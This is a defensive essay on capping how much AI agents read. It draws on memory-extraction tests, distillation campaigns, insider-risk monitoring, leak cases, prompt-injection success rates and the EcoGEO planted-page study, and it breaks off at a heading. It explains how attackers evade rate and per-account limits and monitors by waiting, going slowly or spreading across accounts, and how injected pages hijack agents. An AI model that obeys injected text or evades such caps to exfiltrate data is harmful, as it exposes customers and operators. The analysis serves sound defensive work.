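Many agents keep a long-term memory, a searchable store of notes about the user that lasts across conversations. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it an attacker can extract. They note that common software for building agents stops an agent after five to 20 tool calls per user request. The limit is meant to prevent endless loops, but it also severely restricts how much an attacker can take at each opportunity.

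The table shows the share of records that the weakest and strongest of four methods extracted from an agent's memory. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, and its memory held 200 records.

| Opportunities for the attacker | Weakest method | Strongest method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 25% |
| 20 | 3% | 47% |
| Unlimited (200 in the test) | 3% | 80% |

With one opportunity, the strongest method extracted only 28 of the 200 records, compared with 160 when opportunities were unlimited. The number of results per search mattered less. With unlimited opportunities, the strongest method extracted about 60% of the records when each search returned two, and 90.5% when each returned six. Cutting the results per search by two-thirds reduced the loss by only about one-third, because the attacker could keep searching.

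The limit on tool calls has a serious weakness because it resets with every user request. In another test, the agent remained compromised through 200 later requests, and the strongest method extracted 76.5% of the records after a single initial opportunity. A cap covering the whole period would have been much harder to evade by waiting.

### Slow reading at JSTOR

The same weakness appeared in a case involving a person. JSTOR is a digital library of academic journals to which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) subscribes. MIT's *Report to the President* (2013) describes how a laptop on the university's network copied most of the library in the winter of 2010–11.

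On the evening of 25 September 2010, the laptop began downloading articles and took more than 450,000 in 11 hours, about 41,000 an hour. JSTOR normally asks readers to accept its terms before a download, which also slows automated copying, but the download program skipped that step. The huge number of requests overloaded a server, and JSTOR's engineers noticed them and blocked the laptop's network address. The downloads continued from another address, so the next day the engineers blocked a range of 256 addresses.

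Two weeks later the laptop returned. After every download it deleted its JSTOR cookie, the file a website uses to recognise a returning visitor, so it looked like thousands of different machines. This time several servers failed, and JSTOR cut off all of MIT after only about 8,000 articles. JSTOR restored access three days later, confident that its monitoring would catch any further attempt just as quickly.

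But in late November the downloads resumed at a slower pace and in a different pattern, and JSTOR did not notice until 26 December. It emailed MIT's library that evening, during the holiday closure, and staff read the message on 3 January. JSTOR also blocked the same range of addresses as in September, but the laptop kept downloading through a second address outside that range. Police arrested the programmer Aaron Swartz on 6 January, after more than 4.3 million downloads. MIT News puts the total at about 80% of JSTOR's library.

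The laptop downloaded 4.3 million articles over roughly six weeks, or about 100,000 a day. This was a tenth of the speed in September, but it produced almost ten times as many articles. JSTOR's monitoring evidently responded to the speed and pattern of the requests and had no effective check on the running total. At 100,000 a day, the laptop would have reached a monthly cap of 500,000 articles in five days.

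The monitoring still had some use. MIT's library dealt with 65 cases of excessive use that academic year, and a warning email almost always ended such cases. A speed threshold can work well against people who don't know they are doing anything wrong, but badly against someone who adapts to it.

A thief who has to go slowly also loses little if the data keeps its value. Gegenhuber and colleagues checked 488 million phone numbers scraped from Facebook in 2019, and 58% still belonged to active WhatsApp accounts about six years later. A rate cap that stretched a theft of phone numbers over a year or two would leave most of the numbers usable.

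### Reading through thousands of accounts

A lifetime limit stops an attacker from extracting more data by waiting, but the attacker can still open more accounts. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, an extended version of Hagen's study, notes that messengers usually place no serious restrictions on signing up, so anyone can create many accounts to search the user database.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three large distillation campaigns against its model, Claude, to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which Anthropic's terms prohibit competitors from doing with Claude. Together, the campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spreading requests across many accounts can get around a per-account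 limit in the same way when the target is stored records instead of a model's answers.

DeepSeek's campaign involved at least 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million, which adds up to more than 16 million. Across 24,000 accounts, that is about 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. To cut the total by 90%, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 67 exchanges in its lifetime. But the average per account varied widely between campaigns. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and a cap of 1,000 per account would have stopped most of that campaign.

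Banning accounts didn't stop the companies either, because they reached Claude through resellers that replaced every banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaigns' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the traffic harder to recognise.

A network of that size could copy the retailer's whole database. If each customer account could get the support agent to read 50 records, 20,000 accounts would yield 1,000,000. If WhatsApp limited each account to, say, 10,000 lookups over its lifetime, the same number of accounts could find at most 200 million users, about 6% of the total.

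With a cap on each account, copying N records therefore costs at least p × N/L, where p is the cost of an account and L is the number of records it can read in its lifetime. At 50 records per account, an attacker who can open accounts for one cent each could copy the retailer's database for $200. If the agent served only customers who had paid for an order, and the cheapest order cost $5, copying the database would cost $100,000. Halving the cap doubles the cost, but making accounts harder to obtain can raise it much further without restricting the agent's work.

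### Counting by the responsible party

When someone splits up their reading to stay under a cap, the best response is to keep one total for the person or organisation responsible, across all the accounts they control. JSTOR had trouble in October partly because it counted downloads by cookie, and the laptop could easily get a new one. A total for all of MIT would have included every download, whichever cookie or address it used.

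When a cap applies to a larger group, more innocent people lose access once the group reaches its limit, as everyone at MIT did for three days. A separate cap for each visitor would have been fairer but easy to evade. MIT let guests onto its network if they gave a name and an email address, and the laptop was registered using a service that creates temporary addresses.

The retailer can more easily tell which agents belong together when its own staff use them, because it issues every agent's credentials and can record which employee started each task. With customers, it has to rely on indirect evidence that several accounts are linked. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of use, and it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. The pattern becomes clear when hundreds of accounts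 send tens of thousands of variations on a prompt that may look harmless by itself. The retailer could look for similar signs and give linked accounts one shared allowance, though it would sometimes link people who only share an address.

A joint limit also covers accounts that nobody has linked, and it can be lower than the sum of the individual limits. Suppose the retailer expands to ten support agents, each with its own account. Each agent reads an average of 1,000 records a day, with a standard deviation of 250. The retailer sets each agent's limit at 2,000, four standard deviations above the average, so that it rarely interrupts legitimate work. On an average day, the ten agents then have 10,000 unused reads between them. An attacker who controlled all ten could copy the database in 100 days without disturbing their normal work.

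If the agents' daily reads vary independently, their busy and quiet days partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is 250 × √10, or about 790, and a joint limit four standard deviations above the average is about 13,160 reads a day. That leaves 3,160 spare reads a day, and the theft takes 316 days. With A agents, a joint limit reduces the spare reads by a factor of √A, so it helps most in large fleets.

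In practice the gain will be smaller, because a sale or a delivery strike makes every agent busy at once, and the joint limit has to allow for that. The retailer could raise the joint limit on days when it expects more customers to write in. It would also have to keep the individual limits, because a single hijacked agent could otherwise use the 3,160 spare reads, which are harmless when ten agents share them on a busy day, to read three times its normal amount.

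## What data-loss prevention practice shows

Many companies already use software that would detect an employee suddenly reading three times the normal amount. Data-loss prevention (DLP) products, and the closely related insider-risk products that look for changes in employees' behaviour, rely heavily on volume. They use it mostly to decide whom to investigate, and seldom to stop someone at a fixed limit.

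### Baselines, thresholds and responses

A volume rule starts from a baseline, the amount that is normal for a person or for colleagues in similar jobs. A threshold sets how far above the baseline someone may go. Exceeding the threshold triggers a response, usually an alert and sometimes a block. The documentation for Microsoft Purview, a widely used set of data-security tools, gives numbers for all of these.

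The simplest rules use a fixed count and no baseline. Microsoft's examples for Purview's DLP alerts are more than 100 sensitive files accessed within 60 minutes, or more than 25 MB sent out in the same time. Both add up the activity of many users, so they resemble a limit on a whole fleet of agents. At 400 bytes each, 62,500 of the retailer's customer records would fit into 25 MB.

Purview's insider-risk tool scores each person separately. In an example from Microsoft, an administrator sets three levels for daily activity on SharePoint, the company's file-sharing service. Ten events have a small effect on the risk score, 20 a medium effect and 30 a large one. Downloading a single file can count as one event whatever the file's size, so a spreadsheet of a million customers adds as much to the count as a one-page memo, although an administrator can give sensitive files a higher score.

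Ten downloads may be a lot for a receptionist and very few for an accountant, so the tool can also compare people with their own past activity. Microsoft's *Configure intelligent detections in insider risk management* describes someone who has averaged ten downloads a day over the previous 30 days and then downloads 20. If the administrator has set a minimum of 25, the tool doesn't raise the score for this increase. The minimum prevents many pointless alerts about people who normally download very little, but it also lets someone take 24 files every day, or 8,760 a year, without triggering this check.

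Another check, meant to catch slow theft, adds up what a person has sent out through all channels over 30 days and compares the total with that of the whole organisation or a peer group. According to Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies*, the tool forms peer groups from people who use the same SharePoint sites, sit close together in the organisation or have similar job titles. This check counts data sent out, whereas the running total that JSTOR lacked would have counted data read.

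Many of these policies apply to a person only after some other event makes that person a concern. In Microsoft's template for departing employees, the triggers are a resignation date, a termination date or the deletion of the person's account. This reduces the number of alerts, but an employee who steals data long before resigning may escape notice.

Purview can also block users automatically, though its default settings are cautious. Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* describes a feature that gives users a risk level and can stop those at the highest level from sharing sensitive data. In its quick setup, a user reaches that level only after at least three high-severity sequences, each a chain of suspicious steps such as downloading files, renaming them and emailing them out. The blocking rules start in a test mode that only records what they would have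 blocked. For organisations that want few false positives, Microsoft recommends reserving the highest level for users with a confirmed alert, which means that no amount of downloading leads to a block until an investigator has reviewed the case.

### Why most alerts are false

This caution makes sense because theft is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The detector then raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of alerts are true. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

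In general, if p is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching all ten harmful sessions instead of nine would add only one true alert. The table shows what happens if the company reduces false alarms while still catching 90% of harmful sessions.

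| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about systems for detecting break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and it applies equally to detecting insiders.

One remedy is to require two warning signs before raising an alert. If both had the rates in the example and were independent, the company would get about eight true alerts and ten false ones. Purview's sequences follow this idea. But real warning signs are seldom independent. An employee who moves to a new project may download, rename and share unusually many files, all for the same innocent reason.

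A company can also raise its thresholds, but it then misses more thefts, as Microsoft warns about Purview's setting for fewer alerts. Microsoft's *Manage alert volume in insider risk management* also recommends dismissing low-priority alerts in bulk. Purview's dashboard shows the percentage of resolved alerts that turned out to be real, which would be 0.9% in the example above. That figure is useful for tuning, but it leaves out every theft that triggered no alert.

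A hard cap avoids the problem because nobody has to work out which sessions are harmful. Suppose each of the ten harmful sessions would take 10,000 records within minutes. Alerts that staff read an hour later would come too late to prevent any of the loss. Even if staff could respond instantly, the session that the detector missed would still take 10,000 records. A cap of 50 records per session would limit the total loss from all ten to 500 records.

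Caps also have false positives, but they affect different people. If 1% of honest sessions need more than 50 records, about 1,000 employees or customers have to wait each day. The company can reduce that number by setting the cap well above normal use. With a cap of 200 records, the ten thefts would still yield at most 2,000 records in total.

### What studies of insider detection have found

Researchers can seldom test detectors on real thefts, because companies know of few and publish only some of those. They usually add staged thefts to real or generated logs instead.

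*ELICIT* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) used the first approach. The system looked for employees who were reading outside the scope of their duties, based on signs such as unusual searching, downloading and printing. It caught 84% of the staged insiders with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which meant flagging 23 of 1,548 users a day. A small security team could manage that list, but if one of the 1,548 users were a thief, only about 3.5% of the flags would be correct.

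In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator and colleagues (2013) studied a larger company's records of about 5.5 million actions a day by 5,500 users. A separate team had inserted malicious behaviour into the records. The system ranked each user's activity for each day by how suspicious it looked. At best, the top 50 entries contained 65 times as many malicious ones as a random selection would have. But if ten sessions in 100,000 were harmful, even a 65-fold improvement would leave more than 99% of the top-ranked sessions harmless.

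Much of the other research uses synthetic logs of company logins, emails, web visits and file copies from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2020), in *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning*, trained detectors on a limited number of labelled examples. The detectors caught up to 85% of malicious insiders with a false-positive rate of 0.78%, in some cases within 14 minutes of the first malicious action. If the same rates held for each session in the base-rate example, the company would get eight or nine true alerts a day and about 780 false ones.

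*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor et al., 2017) describes a model that learned what was normal without labelled examples, using counts of each user's daily actions in a simulated company of 4,000 people. On average, malicious activity scored as more suspicious than 95.5% of all activity. In a company of that size, about 180 people a day would still look more suspicious than the malicious user.

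The synthetic results are probably too favourable. The same designers decide how the honest employees and the thieves behave, so a detector may learn patterns specific to the simulation. Real companies also have audits, reorganisations and moves to new software, when many honest people suddenly download far more than usual. The logs Tuor and colleagues used contained only five insiders, so catching one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

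Database logs have an advantage over general office logs because they can show exactly what data a person received. Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues argued in *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems* (2010) that the wording of a query is a poor guide to intent. They instead profiled users by the data their queries returned, and tested the profiles on a real graduate admissions database. However, telling users apart by what they read is easier than detecting which of them is stealing data.

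All the detectors in these studies combine volume with other signs, such as the time of day or the websites a person visits, so their rates can't show how well a volume threshold would work by itself.

### Three leaks at different speeds

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 400,000 reports on the war in Iraq on 5 January 2010 and another 91,000 on the war in Afghanistan three days later. Between 28 March and 9 April, Manning used a program that fetched files automatically to download about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Manning gave all of this material to WikiLeaks. The authorities found out because Manning described the leak in an online chat to the former hacker Adrian Lamo, who reported it. They arrested Manning on 27 May.

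A read cap would probably have greatly reduced the number of documents Manning copied. Even at 200 documents a day, far more than an analyst can read closely, Manning could have copied at most 28,400 in the 142 days between the first bulk download and the arrest, 96% fewer than the 741,000 in the three collections. It is harder to judge how much harm this would have prevented, because Manning could have chosen the most damaging documents, and a cap on the number of files would not have stopped the leak of a single video of a US helicopter attack in Baghdad. Manning also told the court-martial that the war reports were originally a backup for when the network connection failed, and a supervisor might well have approved an exemption from the cap for that purpose.

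Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took much less and took it slowly. The first indictment alleged that he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Legal Newsline reported that a later indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000. That averages about three a day. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and supercomputers, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

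Three files a day is well below the ten daily events at which Purview's example starts to raise a score, although Ding uploaded files only periodically, so the count was higher on some days. According to the first indictment, Ding pasted the files' contents into Apple Notes on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped avoid immediate detection. Google noticed some further uploads in December 2023, but it searched the older logs only after learning that Ding had presented at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

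A read cap would have done almost nothing, because six pages a day is very little reading for an engineer whose job depends on such documents. A policy that began when Ding resigned would have started nearly eight months after the last of the main uploads. A limit on uploads to personal accounts would have been more likely to work. Honest employees have little reason to send confidential documents there, so the limit could have been close to zero, and even a slow thief would have reached it within days.

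Ding received a lighter sentence than the original charges suggested. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

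Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, needed even fewer documents. He shared classified information on the chat service Discord, first as typed text and later as photographs of printed pages. The leak became widely known in April 2023. In 2024 he pleaded guilty to six counts of unlawfully keeping and passing on defence information, and he received 15 years in prison. Some of the documents concerned the war in Ukraine, and any one of them could have done serious damage.

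Teixeira's job was to keep computer systems running, not to analyze intelligence. It required access to a classified network but little reading of the intelligence on it, so a very low cap on intelligence reports might have limited the leak. Removing access to the reports' contents would have been better still. A cap high enough for an intelligence analyst to work would not have stopped Teixeira from reading six documents.

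Teixeira's case also shows that an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Colleagues saw him taking notes on classified material in September 2022, and superiors recorded further concerns in October and in early 2023. The Air Force Inspector General later concluded that some members of the unit had deliberately failed to report what they knew, and that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. An automatic volume alert might have gone to the same people. A cap takes effect without their cooperation, although they might have approved an exception to it.

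### Does DLP reduce losses?

There is little evidence that DLP reduces losses. Vendors can count alerts and blocked transfers, but many of those result from mistakes by honest employees, and a determined thief may use another route after a block. Microsoft states that Adaptive Protection reduces the time it takes to identify and deal with threats, but its documentation doesn't include measurements of the time or data saved.

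Comparing companies that have bought DLP with those that haven't doesn't settle whether it prevents theft. Buyers may have more data to lose, which makes the product look worse, or better security in general, which makes it look better. Buyers also detect more incidents, so a successful installation can appear to increase the number of thefts.

Perhaps the best evidence comes from a hospital study, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Bai and Culbertson, 2022), which followed 444 employees whom monitoring software had flagged for looking at patients' records without authority. Four of the 219 who received a warning email did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no warning. The emails cost almost nothing and reduced repeated snooping by about 95%.

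The study was not fully independent, because Culbertson ran the company that made the monitoring software. It also measured curiosity about individual patients, not bulk theft. It mainly shows that monitoring deters people, since employees changed their behaviour once they knew someone was watching. This benefit doesn't carry over to agents, which don't fear consequences.

No published trial appears to have compared the amount of data lost with and without a volume threshold. A large company could run one fairly easily by leaving the blocking rules in test mode in half of its departments and staging thefts in both halves.

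### What carries over to agents

Security vendors have begun to treat agents much like employees. Microsoft Purview now has a template called Risky Agents, which covers agents built with two of Microsoft's services. It is still in preview but is on by default for every organisation. One of its triggers is activity above the agent's usual level for the day. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) also treats agents as an insider risk, because they can improvise while using legitimate credentials.

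In some respects, agents are easier to monitor than people. The retailer's support agent does the same kind of work all day, and software can link each read to a particular case. An extra 100 records a day would fall within the normal variation of its daily total, but they would be obvious if the agent read them all in one case, where it normally needs five records. The ten support agents are also a much more uniform peer group than ten people with similar job titles, because they run the same model with the same instructions.

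Because the agents are so similar, one poisoned help page could hijack all ten at once, and their reading would rise together without any of them standing out from the group. The retailer should therefore also compare each agent's reading with its own past. A patient attacker can evade both comparisons by having the agents read a few extra records in every case, and only a cap on the longer-term total would limit that.

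Thresholds made for people don't suit how fast agents read. The support agent normally reads 125 records an hour, so an alert at 100 files an hour would go off all day if each record were a file. The agent also reads in bursts. When a courier loses a van full of parcels, it may have to look up 300 customers in two minutes, which looks just like the start of a data theft. The retailer could check for an event that explains the burst, such as the courier's report of the loss, before treating it as suspicious.

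An agent's baseline can also change suddenly when its model is updated. The new version may read twice as many records per case as the old one, which would make a 30-day average misleading for weeks. The retailer can measure the new version's normal reading volume before release by running it on several thousand recorded cases, whereas with an employee it would have to wait for new data.

The largest difference is that a company can pause an agent more quickly and with less harm than it can suspend an employee. Suspending an employee over a false alarm is unfair and expensive, so it makes sense that Purview's cautious configuration waits for a confirmed alert. There is no time to wait for confirmation when an agent can copy a database in minutes, but pausing the agent accuses nobody and is easy to undo. If each agent handles 200 cases a day and the false-alarm rate is 1%, pausing every case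 that goes over the threshold would mean two needless pauses per agent per day.

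## Reading less outside text and the chance of being hijacked

Capping how much outside text an agent reads can also make it less likely that an attacker hijacks the agent. Any web page, email or file from outside the company may contain planted instructions, so an agent that reads fewer of these is less likely to encounter such instructions. The limit of 50 customer records instead restricts what an attacker can take after hijacking the agent.

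### The exposure formula

Suppose each outside item has the same chance p of hijacking the agent, and the items are independent of one another. The agent gets past one item safely with probability 1 − p, and past n items with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of hijacking = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The value of p is the share of items that contain planted instructions multiplied by how often the agent follows them. If one page in 100 contains planted instructions and the agent follows them one time in ten, p is 0.1%.

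The retailer might have a second agent that researches products on the web before its buyers order them. The table shows the chance that an attacker hijacks this agent during one task.

| Outside items read | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 88% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | Almost 100% |

When the risk of a hijack is small, it is nearly proportional to the number of items the agent reads. Cutting the reading from 500 pages to 20 removes about 95% of the risk if each page has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent, but only about 12% if each page has a 10% chance. A cap therefore helps most against attackers who scatter injections across the web and hope that some agent finds one.

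A cap on reading helps much less against an attacker who can write to the agent directly. The support agent has to read the malicious customer's email because it contains the case the agent must handle, and it has to read the day's other 199 emails too. If each email has a 0.1% chance (p) of hijacking the agent, the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 18%. The retailer can limit the extra pages and attachments the agent opens, but not the emails it reads.

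The effects of the two kinds of cap multiply, because one limits the chance of a hijack and the other limits how many records a hijacker can take. If the research agent could also look up customers, and a hijacker always took the full 50 records, the expected loss would be about 20 records per task if the agent read 500 pages and about one record if it read 20.

### Are the attempts independent?

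Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes several tests in which an attacker made many attempts on each of a set of scenarios. It reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the first figure would predict the second, so comparing them checks that assumption. The results below are for models with thinking switched on and without Anthropic's prompt injection filters.

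| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, as predicted | Scenarios broken, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 18 | 7 |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 | 27 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 14 | 6 |
| Browser, 110 scenarios, ten attempts each | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 26 | 10 |

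The formula predicts far too many broken scenarios because the successes cluster. All 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 fell in ten scenarios, where the attacker succeeded 29% of the time, and none fell in the other 100. (In some runs an older model took over after a safety filter blocked a request, so the rates describe each product as a whole.)

Clustering of this kind always lowers the risk for a given average p. Suppose one research task in ten is vulnerable, with a 1% chance of hijacking per page, and the rest are perfectly safe. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a hijacking after 500 pages is just under 10% instead of 39%. However, a cap also protects the vulnerable tasks less. Their risk is 18% at 20 pages and 99% at 500.

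The same flattening shows up in success rates by number of attempts. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with 15. If attempts were independent, the rate for 15 would be 5.8%. The rates for Fable 5.1 were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%, but five successes in more than 7,000 runs are too few to test independence. Among other developers' models, the most resistant had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test.

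Attack success rates were much higher a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate with 100 would be 99%. Few developers publish such figures. When VentureBeat compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic showed how success grew with repeated attempts.

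The formula assumes independent attempts, so it can underestimate the risk from an attacker who sees an attempt fail and changes the wording. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. An attacker who could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. For GPT-5.5, the formula predicts 27% after 64 attempts at the original rate of 0.49%, but the adaptive attacker reached 65.23%. Six of the seven agents were hijacked more often than the formula predicts. The exception was Sonnet 5, at 30.66% compared with a predicted 73%.

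An attacker needs feedback to adapt. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn which agents read it, but a customer who emails the support agent sees its answer and can try again the next day. The retailer should therefore count each sender's messages across all cases.

A good attacker may also need very few attempts. Gray Swan trained a stronger attack program on the 40 coding scenarios, and 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without the extra filters. At that rate, cutting the number of poisoned files from 20 to two lowers the risk only from about 100% to 81%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers can't usually practise on their target. With the filters, the rate was 12.80%, so the filters helped far more than any plausible cap would have.

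A long record of failed attacks doesn't prove that p is zero. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, but he still advises against deploying agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Even if all future attacks resembled those 6,000, p could still be as high as about 0.05%, which would mean a 22% chance of at least one hijacking over 500 items. Willison worries that a more sophisticated attacker would try something different.

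These tests all measure separate attempts, but in a research task, hundreds of pages can be in the same context, where they may reinforce each other.

### An experiment with search budgets

In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) varied how much an agent could read and measured how often planted pages swayed it. They asked an agent running on GPT-5.1 for shopping advice, such as which earbuds to buy, and invented a plausible product for each question. For each product, they wrote an online buying guide that linked to six supporting pages in the style of an official site, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum and a social media post.

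Each ordinary search returned nine real Google results and one planted page, always in fifth place. If the agent searched for the invented product by name, it got only planted pages. The agent chose which results to open. Its instructions set a maximum number of searches and opened pages, five of each by default.

| Maximum searches / pages opened | Recommended the product, 64 questions | Recommended the product, 121 questions |
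|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| 5 / 5 | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| 7 / 7 | 68.8% | 76.9% |

The first increase is probably real, since it is about 16 percentage points in both sets. The second is much less certain, because the rise from 67.2% to 68.8% in the smaller set is a difference of one question, and Ye and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

Comparing these results with the exposure formula means treating each permitted search and page as one opportunity to persuade the agent. A rate of 51.6% after three opportunities implies 21.5% for each one, which predicts 70% after five and 82% after seven. The observed rate was close to the prediction after five but well below it after seven. The larger set shows the same pattern, with predictions of 74% and 85%. The risk again rose with reading and then flattened, although the agent may not have used its whole budget.

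Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, counted a recommendation if the final answer explicitly mentioned and recommended the invented product. The planted pages didn't have to make the agent disobey anyone, because the user had asked for a product and the pages described one that fitted. Even a single plain product page, with no supporting pages, led to a recommendation in 35.9% and 56.2% of cases. Data theft is very different, because the agent must do something the user never asked for, usually with a tool.

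In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks succeeded less often when the agent had to change something in the application than when the goal was only to change its answer. The success rate fell from 40.57% to 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and from 81.43% to 28.52% for GPT-5.5, but only from 97.00% to 91.41% for Kimi K2, so the gap depends heavily on the model.

The size of the effect in *EcoGEO* is therefore weak evidence about theft, but the finding about where the extra reading went probably does carry over. In the smaller set, the agent followed a link from one planted page to another in 1.6% of cases with the smallest budget and 34.4% with the largest. Any of those pages could have contained an injection, so a larger budget gave the attacker more chances to hijack the agent as well as more influence on its answer.

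### Many-shot jailbreaking

Long inputs can also weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) describes an attack in which the user fills the prompt with invented conversations where an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks another harmful question. The attack rarely worked with only a handful of examples, but its success grew along a power law as the number rose to 256. Models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt along the same kind of curve.

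A shorter context window would have stopped the attack completely, but Anthropic didn't want to take long inputs away from users. Training the model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Checking and altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than content. Repeated examples and even random filler text could get a model past its safety training. Developers have replaced the models in both studies several times, so the exact rates are out of date.

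In these attacks the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection the attacker is a third party. The finding still matters for how an operator counts outside text, because a single long file can hold hundreds of examples but count only once against a cap on files. Text tokens are quite a good measure here, though they are a poor measure of how many customers a query exposes. A cap on outside text should limit both the number of items and the length of each.

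### Does reading more help an agent notice manipulation?

A tight cap could do real harm when sources make false claims, because an agent that reads only one review can't compare it with others. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of the relevant pages, and the agent believes whatever most of its sources claim. If the agent reads one randomly chosen page, it is wrong 10% of the time. If it reads five, the attacker must control at least three of them to fool it, so it is wrong only 0.9% of the time. This harm would add to the accuracy that agents lose when they can search less.

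An attacker may need only one of the five pages, rather than a majority, to hijack the agent with injected instructions, and the chance of controlling at least one is 41%. Reading all five therefore makes the agent less likely to believe a lie but more likely to encounter an injection.

Cross-checking also fails if the sources aren't independent. The agent in *EcoGEO* was told to look for alternative sources and verify key claims, but it recommended the invented product more often when it had a larger budget. With the budget fixed at five searches and five pages, going from one supporting page to six raised the recommendation rate from 45.3% to 67.2% in the smaller set and from 55.4% to 71.9% in the larger one. The agent seems to have treated agreement among the attacker's own pages as confirmation.

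This was an unusually hard test for cross-checking because no honest page about the product existed, so a search for its name returned only planted ones. Reading more should help more when the attacker lies about something real, like the safety record of a well-known brand. An agent might also spot a clumsy injection on one page and distrust the whole site, but it has to read the injection first and may obey it before recognizing it.

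### When outside text needs its own cap

A separate cap on outside text makes most sense for an agent that chooses its own reading from a large open collection, needs only a little of it, and can see private data or take actions. The research agent would meet these conditions if the retailer gave it access to customer records. If it can only write reports for the buyers, the worst likely result of a hijacking is bad advice, and a high cap with varied sources is probably safer than a low one. Keeping untrusted text and private data apart altogether is a stronger measure, but some tasks require an agent to read both.

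A single allowance for both kinds of reading would work badly. An agent with 50 units could use all of them on unknown web pages, or run out of customer lookups because it had read too many reviews.

The operator should sort text by who wrote it, not by where it is stored. Customers wrote most of the retailer's 500,000 support tickets, so a search of the archive exposes the agent to both outside text and personal data, and should count towards both caps. A manual that the retailer's staff wrote doesn't need to count towards either cap, as long as outsiders can't edit it.

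Within the overall cap, a smaller cap on pages from any one site would leave room for independent sources. It would not have stopped the attack in *EcoGEO*, whose sample pages all have different web addresses. To guard against such an attack, the retailer could let the agent read freely from a list of publications its buyers already trust and apply the cap only to other sources.

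## What caps cost in capability

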